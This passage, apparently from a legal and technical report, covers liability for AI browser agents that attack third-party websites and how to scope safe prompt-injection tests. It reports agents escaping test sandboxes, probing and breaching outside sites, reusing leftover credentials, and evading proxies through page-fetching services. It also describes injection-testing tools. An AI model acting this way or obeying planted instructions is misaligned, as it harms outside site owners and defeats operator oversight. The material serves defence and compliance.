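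After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user of a browser agent is the person who accesses the site, even if they only asked about a hotel and neither knew of the attack nor intended it. The Ninth Circuit worried that a broad reading of the statute could expose people to criminal liability just for using such a browser. Under its reasoning, users are safe from that liability only if they lack a guilty mind. A user who orders the attack both accesses the site and has a guilty mind, so they are in the same position as someone who attacks with any other program.

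A developer that only supplies the model is usually too far removed to answer for an agent's requests, because it knows that some customers' agents will misbehave but not which ones or where. British law also makes it an offence to supply a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. That might apply to the seller of an agent built for break-ins, but probably not to the supplier of a general model. In most of the 2026 incidents, however, the developer was running the agent itself and has to answer for the requests as the operator.

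In the third version, the tester's agent was meant to break into something. The British and Australian offences require the accused to know that the access was unauthorised, so a tester who honestly believed that the target's owner had agreed has a defence, even if the belief was careless. The American CFAA is less clear, because "intentionally" might apply only to the access or also to the lack of permission. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors and prescription drugs, the Supreme Court required proof that the accused knew they were acting without authorisation. If courts read the CFAA in the same way, the mistaken tester has a defence there too.

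The defence weakens if someone learns of the mistake during the test. In Anthropic's most damaging incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. An employee's knowledge can often count as the employer's. No court has said whether a model's can, and treating it that way would be hard to reconcile with the view that an agent is a tool. An analysis for company lawyers on Mondaq suggests that what the agent understood may affect how investigators judge supervision and foreseeability, but does not settle any legal test of intent. The written reasoning could still matter as a warning in the operator's own records that the operator could have read.

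### Whether an operator who did not know can be guilty

The operator's best argument is that it cannot have intended the attack. These offences require a person to intend the access and, in Britain and Australia, to know that it was unauthorised. The travel company wanted to find the price of a room, and it learned of the attack weeks later, if at all.

This defence to the access offences probably holds in Britain and Australia, but it is easier to challenge in the United States. A prosecutor there could argue that the company intended its agent to access the hotel's website and that the access was in fact unauthorised, so the company's ignorance is no excuse. *Ruan* counts against that argument. So does the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which the Ninth Circuit applied to Perplexity's benefit.

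An operator is not guilty of the access offence merely for accepting a high risk that its agent will break into something. A reckless person knows of a risk and takes it without good reason, and an operator that gives a persistent agent open internet access seems to fit that description. But in the computer-misuse offences set out above, recklessness relates only to the damage. The prosecution must still prove intentional access, or knowledge that the act or change was unauthorised.

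Personal data is an exception. Section 170 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to obtain such data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls it. If the agent copied the guest list, and the company had been aware of a serious risk that it would do something like that, a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone knew about this particular theft.

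Ignorance is a better excuse for an operator's first incident than for its second. An operator that sees an attack in its logs and lets the agent continue knows what is happening. An operator that strongly suspects an attack and avoids checking may be in the same legal position, because American courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge.

Much might depend on dates in OpenAI's case. Its agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, and the company has conceded that "some early signals" should have prompted an earlier response. A complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The main attack came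 on 10 and 11 July.

Senator Josh Hawley has alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were going rogue and let the tests continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the outside review by Wijk and colleagues did not establish when the company found out. Knowing that the agents had broken an internal rule would also be less damning than knowing that they were attacking another company.

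An operator's intent is harder to judge when it starts many runs. Suppose its own tests show that one run in a thousand attacks an outside site, and it then starts 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, it can be more than 99.99% sure that at least one will attack a site. English juries may infer that a person intended a result if that person knew it was virtually certain to follow from their actions. Courts developed that rule for single acts with foreseeable victims, and none has applied it where the operator didn't know in advance which run would attack or which website it would hit. An operator that publishes its failure rate might be creating evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to publish.

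A company can form intent only through people, and the rules for convicting companies assume that a person committed the crime. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to hold a company liable when poor supervision allowed someone acting under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. This would fit a company that supervised its AI agent carelessly, but the article requires the offender to be a natural person. Australia's Criminal Code also lets a court attribute fault to a company whose culture tolerated lawbreaking, but it was written with human employees in mind.

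### Paying for the damage

The CFAA allows victims to sue for damages without waiting for a prosecutor, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* lists intentional access without authorisation among the things Amazon had to prove. Losses include the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the damage, so a hotel that pays a consultant $200 an hour would reach the threshold after 25 hours. But the volunteer who spent weeks cleaning up the German wiki might struggle to show any cost.

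A civil claimant can meet the monetary requirement more easily than they can prove that the defendant violated the statute, which involves the same difficulty over intent that a prosecutor faces. The CFAA also rules out claims for negligent design of software, which removes the most natural basis for suing the model's developer.

To prove ordinary negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm. The claimant does not have to prove intent. The disclosures of 2026 make it much harder for an AI developer to claim that it could not have imagined such an attack. By July, OpenAI already had its own warnings from May and June. California's attorney general argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los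 Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

For the travel company the evidence is more mixed. According to the analysis on Mondaq, none of the first three disclosures, from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, came from ordinary commercial use. A company that uses a filtered commercial model to answer questions about hotels could fairly say that its situation was different. It would have less of an excuse if its agent were hijacked, since the US government had published high success rates for such attacks as early as January 2025. The injector's crime would not necessarily free the operator from liability, because courts often hold people liable for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing when that was the very risk they should have guarded against.

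A bigger obstacle is the type of loss. A hotel whose site is down for a night loses bookings, and both American and English courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the defendant. Corrupted or deleted data might count as property damage, but courts disagree. The hotel would have to show more than that the harm was foreseeable, and no court has yet ruled on a negligence claim over an agent's attack on a third party.

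A breach of contract claim is sometimes simpler than one under the CFAA. hiQ won against LinkedIn on the CFAA, but the trial court found that its scraping and use of fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent injunction. The Ninth Circuit also noted that Amazon remains free to enforce its terms. In AISI's case, GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent had violated its terms.

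However, a contract binds only those who agree to it. A page fetcher that reads a hotel's site without opening an account may never have agreed to the site's terms, and courts often won't enforce terms that sit behind a link at the bottom of a page. If the agent does click "I agree", its operator may well be bound. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which an electronic agent can form a contract without any person knowing about it. The law was written in 1999 with far simpler programs in mind, but its wording has no exception for more capable ones.

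Data protection law adds duties that apply whether or not anyone meant harm, and regardless of how much the agent understood. If the agent took the guest list, the hotel in Porto would have to tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the guests were unlikely to be at risk. The travel company would be holding personal data that it probably has no lawful basis to keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, guests who suffered harm could claim compensation from a company responsible for unlawful processing. If the hijacked agent also sent out the travel company's own customers' details, the company would have to report its own breach.

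### Investigations and lawsuits since July 2026

American authorities have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of attorneys general told the company to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

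The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, not whether an agent's requests were a crime against the website that received them.

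In the lawsuit closest to that matter, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. LASST relies on a California hacking law that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes it to be accessed", and argues that launching the agents fits that description. It also cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, which bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

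That section stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". A company can deny knowledge without blaming its software. No court has interpreted the section in a case like this.

LASST must also show that it suffered an injury itself, because it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and Hugging Face is not a party. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has a chance. LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, says it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing.

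Florida sued OpenAI in June over other matters. On 28 September, the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing the attacks on Hugging Face, the software registry RubyGems and an Australian government site. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

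California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

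According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. These incidents did not necessarily involve attacks on outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

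California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or affected consumer as a violation. The state's more important demands are that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models.

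The state largely avoids the question of intent because its claims, misleading the public and creating a nuisance, do not require proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter another company's computers. LASST's hacking claim does require proof of knowledge, so it is more likely to produce a ruling on who accesses a website when an agent acts alone. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law in either case, and none of these American actions is a criminal prosecution.

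Australia found its criminal law inadequate after the Medicare intrusion. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some experts called for charges. But when the government announced its response on 10 November, it did not expect OpenAI to face any penalty, and Albanese called the hack minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The government plans a new AI safety regulator and compulsory incident reporting, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly.

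The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that did not take reasonable precautions. Prosecutors could then argue about what the company did beforehand, without having to prove that it wanted or knew about a particular intrusion. Edison notes that the government has not said how much a company would have to know, or how careless it would have to be. The government expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027.

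## Getting permission and writing the scope of a test

The travel company has good reason to find out whether a planted hotel review could make its agent attack another website. The obvious test is to plant a review and watch what the agent does, but this is also what someone carrying out a real injection attack would do. If the agent then attacks a stranger's site, the tester can hardly claim to be surprised, whereas the operator of an agent that misbehaved on its own might be able to.

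The owner of every system that the agent could attack during the test has to agree beforehand. An agent that can fetch any public page could attack too many systems for the tester to ask every owner, so the test has to be designed so that the agent can reach only systems whose owners have agreed.

### Who can agree to what

The company can agree to attacks on its own property, including the program around the model, the booking system and its machines. The person who signs must have authority over those systems. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire at a county courthouse. Officials of the state's courts had hired them and given them a letter of permission, but the sheriff held that the state couldn't let anyone break into a county building. According to CodeAnt AI, a software vendor that publishes a template for such letters, a better-drafted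 letter would have cleared this up in minutes. That seems optimistic, because the state and the county disagreed about who could sign, and a second signature from the county would have helped more.

The company's consent also covers only its own systems. Its booking system passes reservations on to hotels, so even a test of that system needs either the hotels' agreement or a copy of it with the outgoing connection removed.

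The travel company also needs the airline's permission to test the airline's interface. AppOmni (2023), a company that secures online business software, has a sensible rule for its researchers. They may test the applications of a customer or partner who has agreed, or an environment that the firm has acquired for itself. For anyone else's application, they need explicit written authorisation from its owner. Airlines often give their partners a test version of their interface, but the airline still owns it and provides it for checking that bookings work. The travel company should therefore ask in writing whether it may send hostile requests there.

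*Security Assessment*, a California government guide, includes a letter for asking a vendor about a planned test. Its subject line describes it as both a request for approval and a notification. A tester can go ahead after sending a notification, but a request for approval needs an answer, and the tester can't treat silence as approval.

The company's cloud host can also restrict the test, because the test runs on its machines and uses its network addresses. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud generally let customers test their own resources without asking first, although Amazon limits this to a list of services. The permission covers only what the customer rents, not other customers' systems or the provider's own infrastructure, and providers usually prohibit floods of traffic or set separate rules for them. A smaller host may require approval for any test. Providers revise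 these rules, so the tester should keep a dated copy of the version in force.

Anyone who tests an agent also sends hostile text through the model supplier's service, which may trigger the supplier's misuse filters or breach its usage policy. The supplier can permit this. If it also runs the page-fetching tool, its servers would send any requests the hijacked agent made, so the tester would need its permission for those too. The supplier can't consent on behalf of the sites that receive the requests, and its bug bounty doesn't change that. OpenAI's bounty, for instance, invites reports of flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

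A website's bug bounty allows outsiders to look for flaws in that site if they keep to its terms, but it does not offer the site as a place to test what a hijacked AI travel agent does. The terms typically list the hosts and permitted methods, and often exclude automated scanning. A shared standard for reporting flaws does not grant the missing permission either. *FAST* (2026), a draft standard for agents that find and report vulnerabilities, includes an explicit warning that it does not authorise testing and that all authorisation comes from the programme's own scope and rules.

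Most sites have no bug bounty program, only terms of use, which matter most when the test needs an account. Posting a fake review would breach the terms of most travel sites. It would also expose other companies' agents to the planted text, though their operators have not agreed to the test. A tester should plant text only where outside agents cannot read it.

### What protects researchers, and from whom

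Several governments and companies have promised not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers. These promises help someone who tests the system of the company that made them, but they do little for a tester whose agent has harmed somebody else.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy guides prosecutors' discretion, but defendants can't enforce it in court. It is therefore weaker than CyberScoop's description, which says the department would no longer seek such charges. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a website's owner from suing.

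The definition of good-faith research also causes trouble. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same wording in its safe harbour, a published promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. The researcher must access a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM, which added itself to the list. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve the security of the class of machines or services "to which the accessed computer belongs", or to protect their users.

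The harm condition concerns how the researcher designed the work, so a carefully sealed test might still meet it despite an accident. The last condition is harder to meet. If the travel company's agent breaks into a rival hotel's website during a test, the findings will mostly improve the security of agents, not of hotel websites. A prosecutor might interpret the condition generously, but relying on that would be risky for a tester.

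Researchers have also worried that promises written for ordinary software don't clearly cover AI. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to give organisations standard wording for authorising tests of AI systems. A company that adopts such a statement gives up only its own claims. HackerOne's guidance on its older safe harbour describes the research as protected from legal action "by them", meaning the organisation that makes the statement. If the travel company adopted the AI version, an outside researcher could test its agent without fearing legal action from the company, but the airline and the hotel in Porto would keep all their rights. Under the older safe harbour, HackerOne also expects researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, which surely includes a test in which an agent might reach outsiders.

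British testers have less legal protection because the Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research. In January 2025 the science minister rejected amendments that would have added one, arguing that criminals could exploit it. In December 2025 the security minister promised reform. According to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included the reform in a planned National Security Bill.

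It is unclear what the bill will do for researchers. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* quotes a promise in the government's briefing notes to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the same change as updated powers for law enforcement and does not mention a defence. The government has not yet published the wording of a defence.

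The campaign has proposed its own defence, which would depend on whether the benefits outweighed the harms, whether the researcher took all reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and whether the researcher was competent and meant well. This could in principle cover accidental harm to a third party, but a tester who had left an internet connection open by mistake would have trouble showing that they took all reasonable steps.

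The hotel in the running example is in Porto, and Portugal already has a law of this kind. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) reports that a 2025 decree protects good-faith security work, even some work without explicit permission. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful acts such as flooding a site with traffic or installing malware, and delete any data within 10 days of the fix. Someone who finds and reports a flaw in the hotel's booking page may well qualify. The operator of an agent that copies the guest list because of instructions planted in a review probably wouldn't qualify, because the agent wasn't looking for vulnerabilities to report.

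The campaign lists Portugal among eight places that protect researchers, along with the United States and Australia. The list mixes different kinds of protection, including a Portuguese statute and an American policy on when to prosecute. A tester working across borders would have to check each country's conditions, which is another reason to keep the agent's requests within the tester's own country.

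### Replicas, reserved names and stand-in victims

Harmless testing requires a target that the tester owns. Syros and colleagues used isolated copies of web applications. A tester can plant text anywhere in a copy, let the agent damage anything in it, and restore everything before the next run. The travel company can copy its own booking system and replace the real customers with invented ones. It should write its own hotel page instead of copying someone else's.

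A replica leaves out the rest of the web. When the direct route failed, OpenAI's research agents turned to link scanners, an archive and a neglected wiki. A small replica has no comparable sites, so a good result there may mean only that the agent had nothing else to try.

The replica also needs a domain name, and an invented one may already belong to somebody. Internet standards reserve a few endings, including .test, that nobody can register publicly, so a request that leaks out of the test network won't reach anyone's site by that name. The standards also reserve example.com for documentation, but it is less suitable because it has a real server behind it. For IP addresses, a tester can use the private ranges, which routers on the public internet don't forward traffic to.

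The drawback of .test is that a model may recognise it as a domain reserved for testing, and it's hard to predict how this would affect the results. The model may behave better than usual, or it may conclude that nothing is real and attack more freely, as Mythos 5 did. Registering an ordinary-looking domain avoids this problem for a few dollars a year. The tester should keep the registration well after the test, because the planted text may survive in a log or a stored page, and a new owner of the domain would receive any requests the text triggered.

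To test attacks on outsiders, the tester needs a server that stands in for the third party. F5's researchers and Flesch both used their own servers this way. For the travel company, the stand-in would be a mock website for a rival hotel, with an invented guest list and one deliberate flaw. Its logs would record each request in full, so the tester could see what a real victim would have received and whether the agent tried to exploit the flaw.

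The stand-in has no other visitors, no firewall and no reputation, so it can show what the agent sends but not whether a real site would block the requests, crash under them or detect them. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* complains that many penetration tests fail to imitate a real attacker because the client has artificially narrowed the scope. That matters less here because the travel company wants to know whether its agent would launch an attack, and a request to a stand-in shows that almost as well as a request to a real hotel's site.

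### Changing the page on its way to the agent

Mock pages don't work well with an agent that has an allowlist, a list of the only destinations it may visit. The agent can't open the tester's page unless someone adds it to the list, and then the test is no longer of the agent as the company runs it. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this by altering pages from sites the agent is already allowed to visit.

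The tool is a proxy, a program through which all the agent's web traffic passes. When the agent requests an approved page, the proxy forwards the request to the site unchanged. It then inserts an instruction into the normal page that the site returns and sends the altered page to the agent. Nobody else sees the inserted text, because the site's own copy never changes.

The instructions come from a library of 820 texts that Chen and colleagues collected from six published sources, including AgentDojo. The tester chooses how to disguise each text (as a comment in the page's code, as invisible text or as part of an ordinary paragraph) and which of six places on the page to put it in. Many are instructions to send data to an outside address. A small separate server, the tracker, acts as that address and records any request it receives, so the tester can confirm a successful attack without modifying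 the agent. The paper presents a design rather than an experiment, so it gives no success rates.

This design is the most realistic, but it protects outsiders the least. It doesn't change the sites' content, but their servers still receive every request, including those the agent sends after reading the planted text. If that text tells the agent to attack the site it is reading, any resulting attack reaches the real site, because the tracker catches only requests addressed to it.

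The number of requests could also burden the site being tested. The 820 texts, three ways to disguise them and six places to put them make 14,760 combinations for a single page. If each run fetched four pages from the website of the hotel in Porto, trying every combination once would send it 59,040 requests. A tester who doesn't name a target gets planted text in pages from every site the agent visits, although Chen and colleagues call the default settings conservative.

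A tester can keep most of the benefit by saving each page once, on an ordinary visit, and having the proxy answer from the saved copy after that. All other requests go to a stand-in. The agent still sees approved addresses, so the allowlist doesn't need to change, but the test loses anything that changes between visits or depends on the site's reply to a form. This version also relies on the proxy to intercept every request. If the proxy fails, a request for the hotel's address goes to the hotel, whereas a request for a .test name would not reach any site.

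The borrowed texts were written for other experiments and may name real companies or addresses, which the tester should replace with the stand-in's before use. Hiding an instruction in a comment tests very little if the agent's program strips out comments before the model sees the page.

### A scope for the travel company's test

The scope of a test is the written list of systems, actions, times and request rates that its permission covers. It is usually part of the rules of engagement, the document in which the two sides agree how the test will run. The template in SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US standards agency NIST, covers the schedule, staff, target systems, systems that testers must leave alone, incident handling and signatures. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by practitioners, advises testers to verify that the client owns each target and to deal separately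 with any third party that hosts it. O'Reilly's *Sample Rules of Engagement* is a shorter template that covers the same main points and also serves as the authorisation to proceed.

The two guides assume human testers, who would normally ask someone before attacking a company they had never heard of. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (*APTS*, 2026), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, covers platforms that choose their own actions. It has 173 requirements in three tiers, and a platform in the lowest tier must stay within scope, stop immediately when told to and leave an audit trail. Its overview presents it as a complement to the older guides. No body certifies compliance and a vendor may assess itself, so a buyer should ask for the evidence behind any claim to meet the standard.

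The standard is for agents that test other systems. The travel company's agent needs the same limits even though it is the one being tested, because a planted review may turn it into an attacker. The scope below is for a test in which the agent answers questions about hotels in Porto and reads a planted review containing instructions to attack a rival's website. The names, addresses and dates are invented, and the last column gives the related OWASP requirements.

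| Item | Agreed entry | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | To learn whether a planted review makes the agent attack another site. The technology director, who controls every target, signs | SE-001 |
| Hotel page with the review | hotel.test, 10.20.0.20. Proof: the company's page, on a server in its equipment register | SE-002, SE-003 |
| Copy of the booking system | bookings.test, 10.20.0.10. Proof: equipment register. No outgoing link to hotels | SE-002, SE-003 |
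| Stand-in airline | airline.test, 10.20.0.30. Proof: the company's own code and server. The real airline is out of scope | SE-002, SE-003 |
| Stand-in victim | rival.test, 10.20.0.40. Proof: equipment register. One deliberate flaw and an invented guest list | SE-002, SE-003 |
| Model supplier's interface | For calls to the model only, never a target. Supplier's written consent on file. Supplier-run web tools off | SE-009 |
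| Methods | GET on hotel.test and rival.test; GET and POST on airline.test; GET, POST and DELETE on bookings.test | SE-006, SC-020 |
| Accounts | One staff account and one dummy airline key, new for this test and valid only until it ends. Invented customers | SE-023 |
| Request rates | One request every two seconds and 200 in total per run. Five runs at a time, 300 in all | SE-019, SC-004 |
| Hours | 12–14 January 2027, 10:00–16:00 UTC | SE-004, SE-008 |
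| Forbidden acts | Using any other host, contacting people, opening accounts, publishing code, using credentials from outside the test | SE-009 |
| Contacts | Test lead and deputy, on call throughout; network engineer; company lawyer; model supplier's security desk | HO-014, HO-015 |
| Stop conditions | End the run if the agent tries an unlisted host. End the whole test if any request gets out, if a real person or organisation may be affected, or if a contact asks | SC-009, SC-010, HO-013 |

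Anything the table doesn't list is out of scope. A list of exclusions may be enough for a human tester, but nobody could write one long enough for an agent that improvises. The forbidden acts are listed because agents did nearly all of them in 2026.

The model supplier's interface has its own row because the model usually runs on the supplier's servers, so the test network can't be completely offline. The row also rules out web tools that the supplier runs, since those would send requests from outside the test network.

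The Mondaq analysis for company lawyers suggests checking that each account an agent uses is tied to a single system, purpose, owner and time period. In AISI's test, later agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the accounts in the table expire when the test ends.

The request limits allow at most 60,000 requests. At the stated pace, 300 full runs would take six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves time to stop and investigate within the 18 hours available. But a cap on total requests may not be enough for every kind of action. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits one form of password guessing to a single attempt per account per hour. Without such a limit, a handful of requests could lock staff out of their accounts.

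The company chose 300 runs because, if none of them attacks the stand-in and the runs are independent, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That holds only for this model, this set-up and this planted text. CAISI's tests showed that better-written attacks can succeed far more often, so a clean result with one review is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an attacker who keeps revising it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a second standard on when others can rely on an autonomous test's results, and it also ties the results to a declared scope. The company should therefore publish or file the scope with the findings.

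A program can check requests against a test's scope only if the scope is in a form it can read. In *docs*, Hinotoi-agent (2026) added a machine-readable template for rules of engagement to the OWASP standard in April, with examples in three common data formats. People should still decide how to fill it in. Before a test starts, Cobalt, which sells autonomous tests, agrees on the targets, the login roles and the points that need human approval.

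### What to tell the agent

The agent's instructions should state its limits, because a model can't be expected to infer them from its surroundings. Anthropic points out that practice environments often contain realistic details, so a target that looks real doesn't clearly show a model that it has left the exercise.

The instructions must also be true, especially about internet access. Anthropic thinks that telling its models the truth about their access might have changed how they treated the real systems they found. The tester should therefore check the connection before describing it. They can do this by trying to reach an outside server of their own from every machine in the test and through every tool. If nothing arrives, the instructions can state that the agent's tools reach four named hosts and nothing else. They should also tell the agent that it must stop and report if it ever reaches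 another system, even if it thinks the system is part of the exercise, as Opus 4.7 did in two runs.

The travel company's agent doesn't normally work with a list of four hosts. Adding one may make it harder to hijack than the agent that customers use, which could skew the results. The company could run half the test with the agent's usual instructions and half with the limits added, keeping the software the same. The comparison would show how much the instructions alone help, which OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack couldn't show. Running without the limits is acceptable only in a network that contains the agent whatever it does. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

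The tester should then check that someone can finish the task within the scope. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, after the prompt errors in its own test. For the travel company, a member of staff can take the agent's place and try to answer the customer's question using only the listed hosts, methods and accounts. If they need anything else, either the task or the scope is wrong.

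A test of whether the agent escalates on its own needs an obstacle. The company might make the hotel's price page return an error and see whether the agent tries odd addresses or a key left in the page's code. Since there is no price to find, the instructions should tell the agent that it can report the price as unavailable, and the grading should count that answer as a pass. Otherwise the company would be rewarding escalation.

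Finally, the tester should look up every name in the test material wherever the public registers such names. This includes packages, code repositories, user accounts and email addresses, as well as companies and their domains. In the Mythos 5 incident, the fictional company's setup instructions told new developers to install a package that didn't exist on the public Python registry, and the model saw that it could publish one under that name. An unclaimed name isn't necessarily safe, because the agent or a stranger could claim it. The tester should either replace it with a name that the company controls or make sure that the agent can't reach the registry, and should repeat the search on the morning of the test.

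## Limiting the requests that can leave

The scope of the travel company's test names four hosts, but a written list doesn't block requests to other hosts. A program outside the model has to do that by enforcing an egress control, which is a rule about which network traffic may leave the agent's environment. The control works whether an outsider hijacked the agent, a user ordered the attack or the agent attacked a site to finish a task, because it depends on the request and not on the reason for it. The company's live agent needs such rules even more than the test does, since it has to use the real internet.

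### No network at all

The strictest control is to disconnect the agent. Anthropic made this the default for hacking tests in August 2026. A test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

An agent disconnected from the web can't look up tonight's room price, but it can still read stored pages, as OpenAI's research agents now do. The travel company could save its hotels' pages every night and use the copies to answer questions about parking. Each hotel would then get one request per page per night, however many customers asked. Bookings would still need a live connection.

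This control fails when another system in the environment can send requests to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents reached Hugging Face in July by getting a package manager, the internal service that supplied their software, to send requests for them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that in May, agents had written a file to a Hugging Face repository through OpenAI's web cache. A cache protects outside websites only if it refuses requests for anything it hasn't stored.

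OpenAI now puts high-risk agents behind two independent network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It has also added controls to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. An operator of any size can do the same by keeping the network rules on a machine where the agent has no account.

### A list of permitted destinations

An allowlist limits the agent to hosts the operator has approved. The operator configures the network so that the agent's machine can connect only to a proxy, which forwards a request only if its host is on the list. If the agent can also connect without the proxy, it can bypass the list.

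Some operators list permitted sites by numerical network address instead of host name, which works badly for many large sites. *Pitfall* (2026) describes a rule that listed Anthropic's published addresses but blocked every call to Anthropic, because the traffic went first to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for other people's websites. Listing Cloudflare's addresses would have restored the connection, but millions of Cloudflare's customers share those addresses, so the agent could have reached their sites too. The fix was to make a proxy the only permitted route out.

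An allowlist doesn't prevent hijacking. Chen and colleagues point out that any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved site can carry planted text. The review that hijacks the travel company's agent may well be on a site the company approved years ago. But if the review contains instructions to attack a rival hotel whose site isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the request, even if nobody has noticed the review. The allowlist doesn't protect the approved sites, which the agent can still flood or probe.

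An approved site that fetches pages for its visitors can let agents reach sites that aren't on the list. Cable and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents used urlquery.net this way. If an operator had approved urlquery.net as a security tool, the operator's agents could have used it to reach almost any public website. Cable and colleagues also traced a flood of requests that reached the US Department of Education through the Portuguese web archive. A proxy would have recorded those requests as visits to the archive. In a test of Gemini agents by the security company Trajectory Labs, an agent used a page-reading service to get around a proxy that blocked direct connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

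Translation sites, link previewers and services that run a visitor's code can all widen the list in this way. Before approving a site, the operator should check whether it ever requests an address that a visitor supplies. If it does, the operator can leave it off the list or permit only the pages that don't. The problem also affects companies outside AI. GitLab (2026), which makes software for developers, warns that any system that runs code behind such a list, including the machines that build and test ordinary programs, has the same structure as the sandbox in the Hugging Face case.

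The list of allowed websites also takes work to maintain, and it makes the agent less useful. A company that sells rooms in 600 hotels can list those hotels' websites, but its agent then can't check the parking at any other hotel.

### Methods, paths and redirects

A proxy can also check what a request asks for. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can read the host's name but not the method, path or body. To make those readable, the operator can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, or have each tool pass its request unencrypted to the proxy to send. Either way, customers' details and passwords pass through the proxy in readable form, so the operator has to secure the proxy well.

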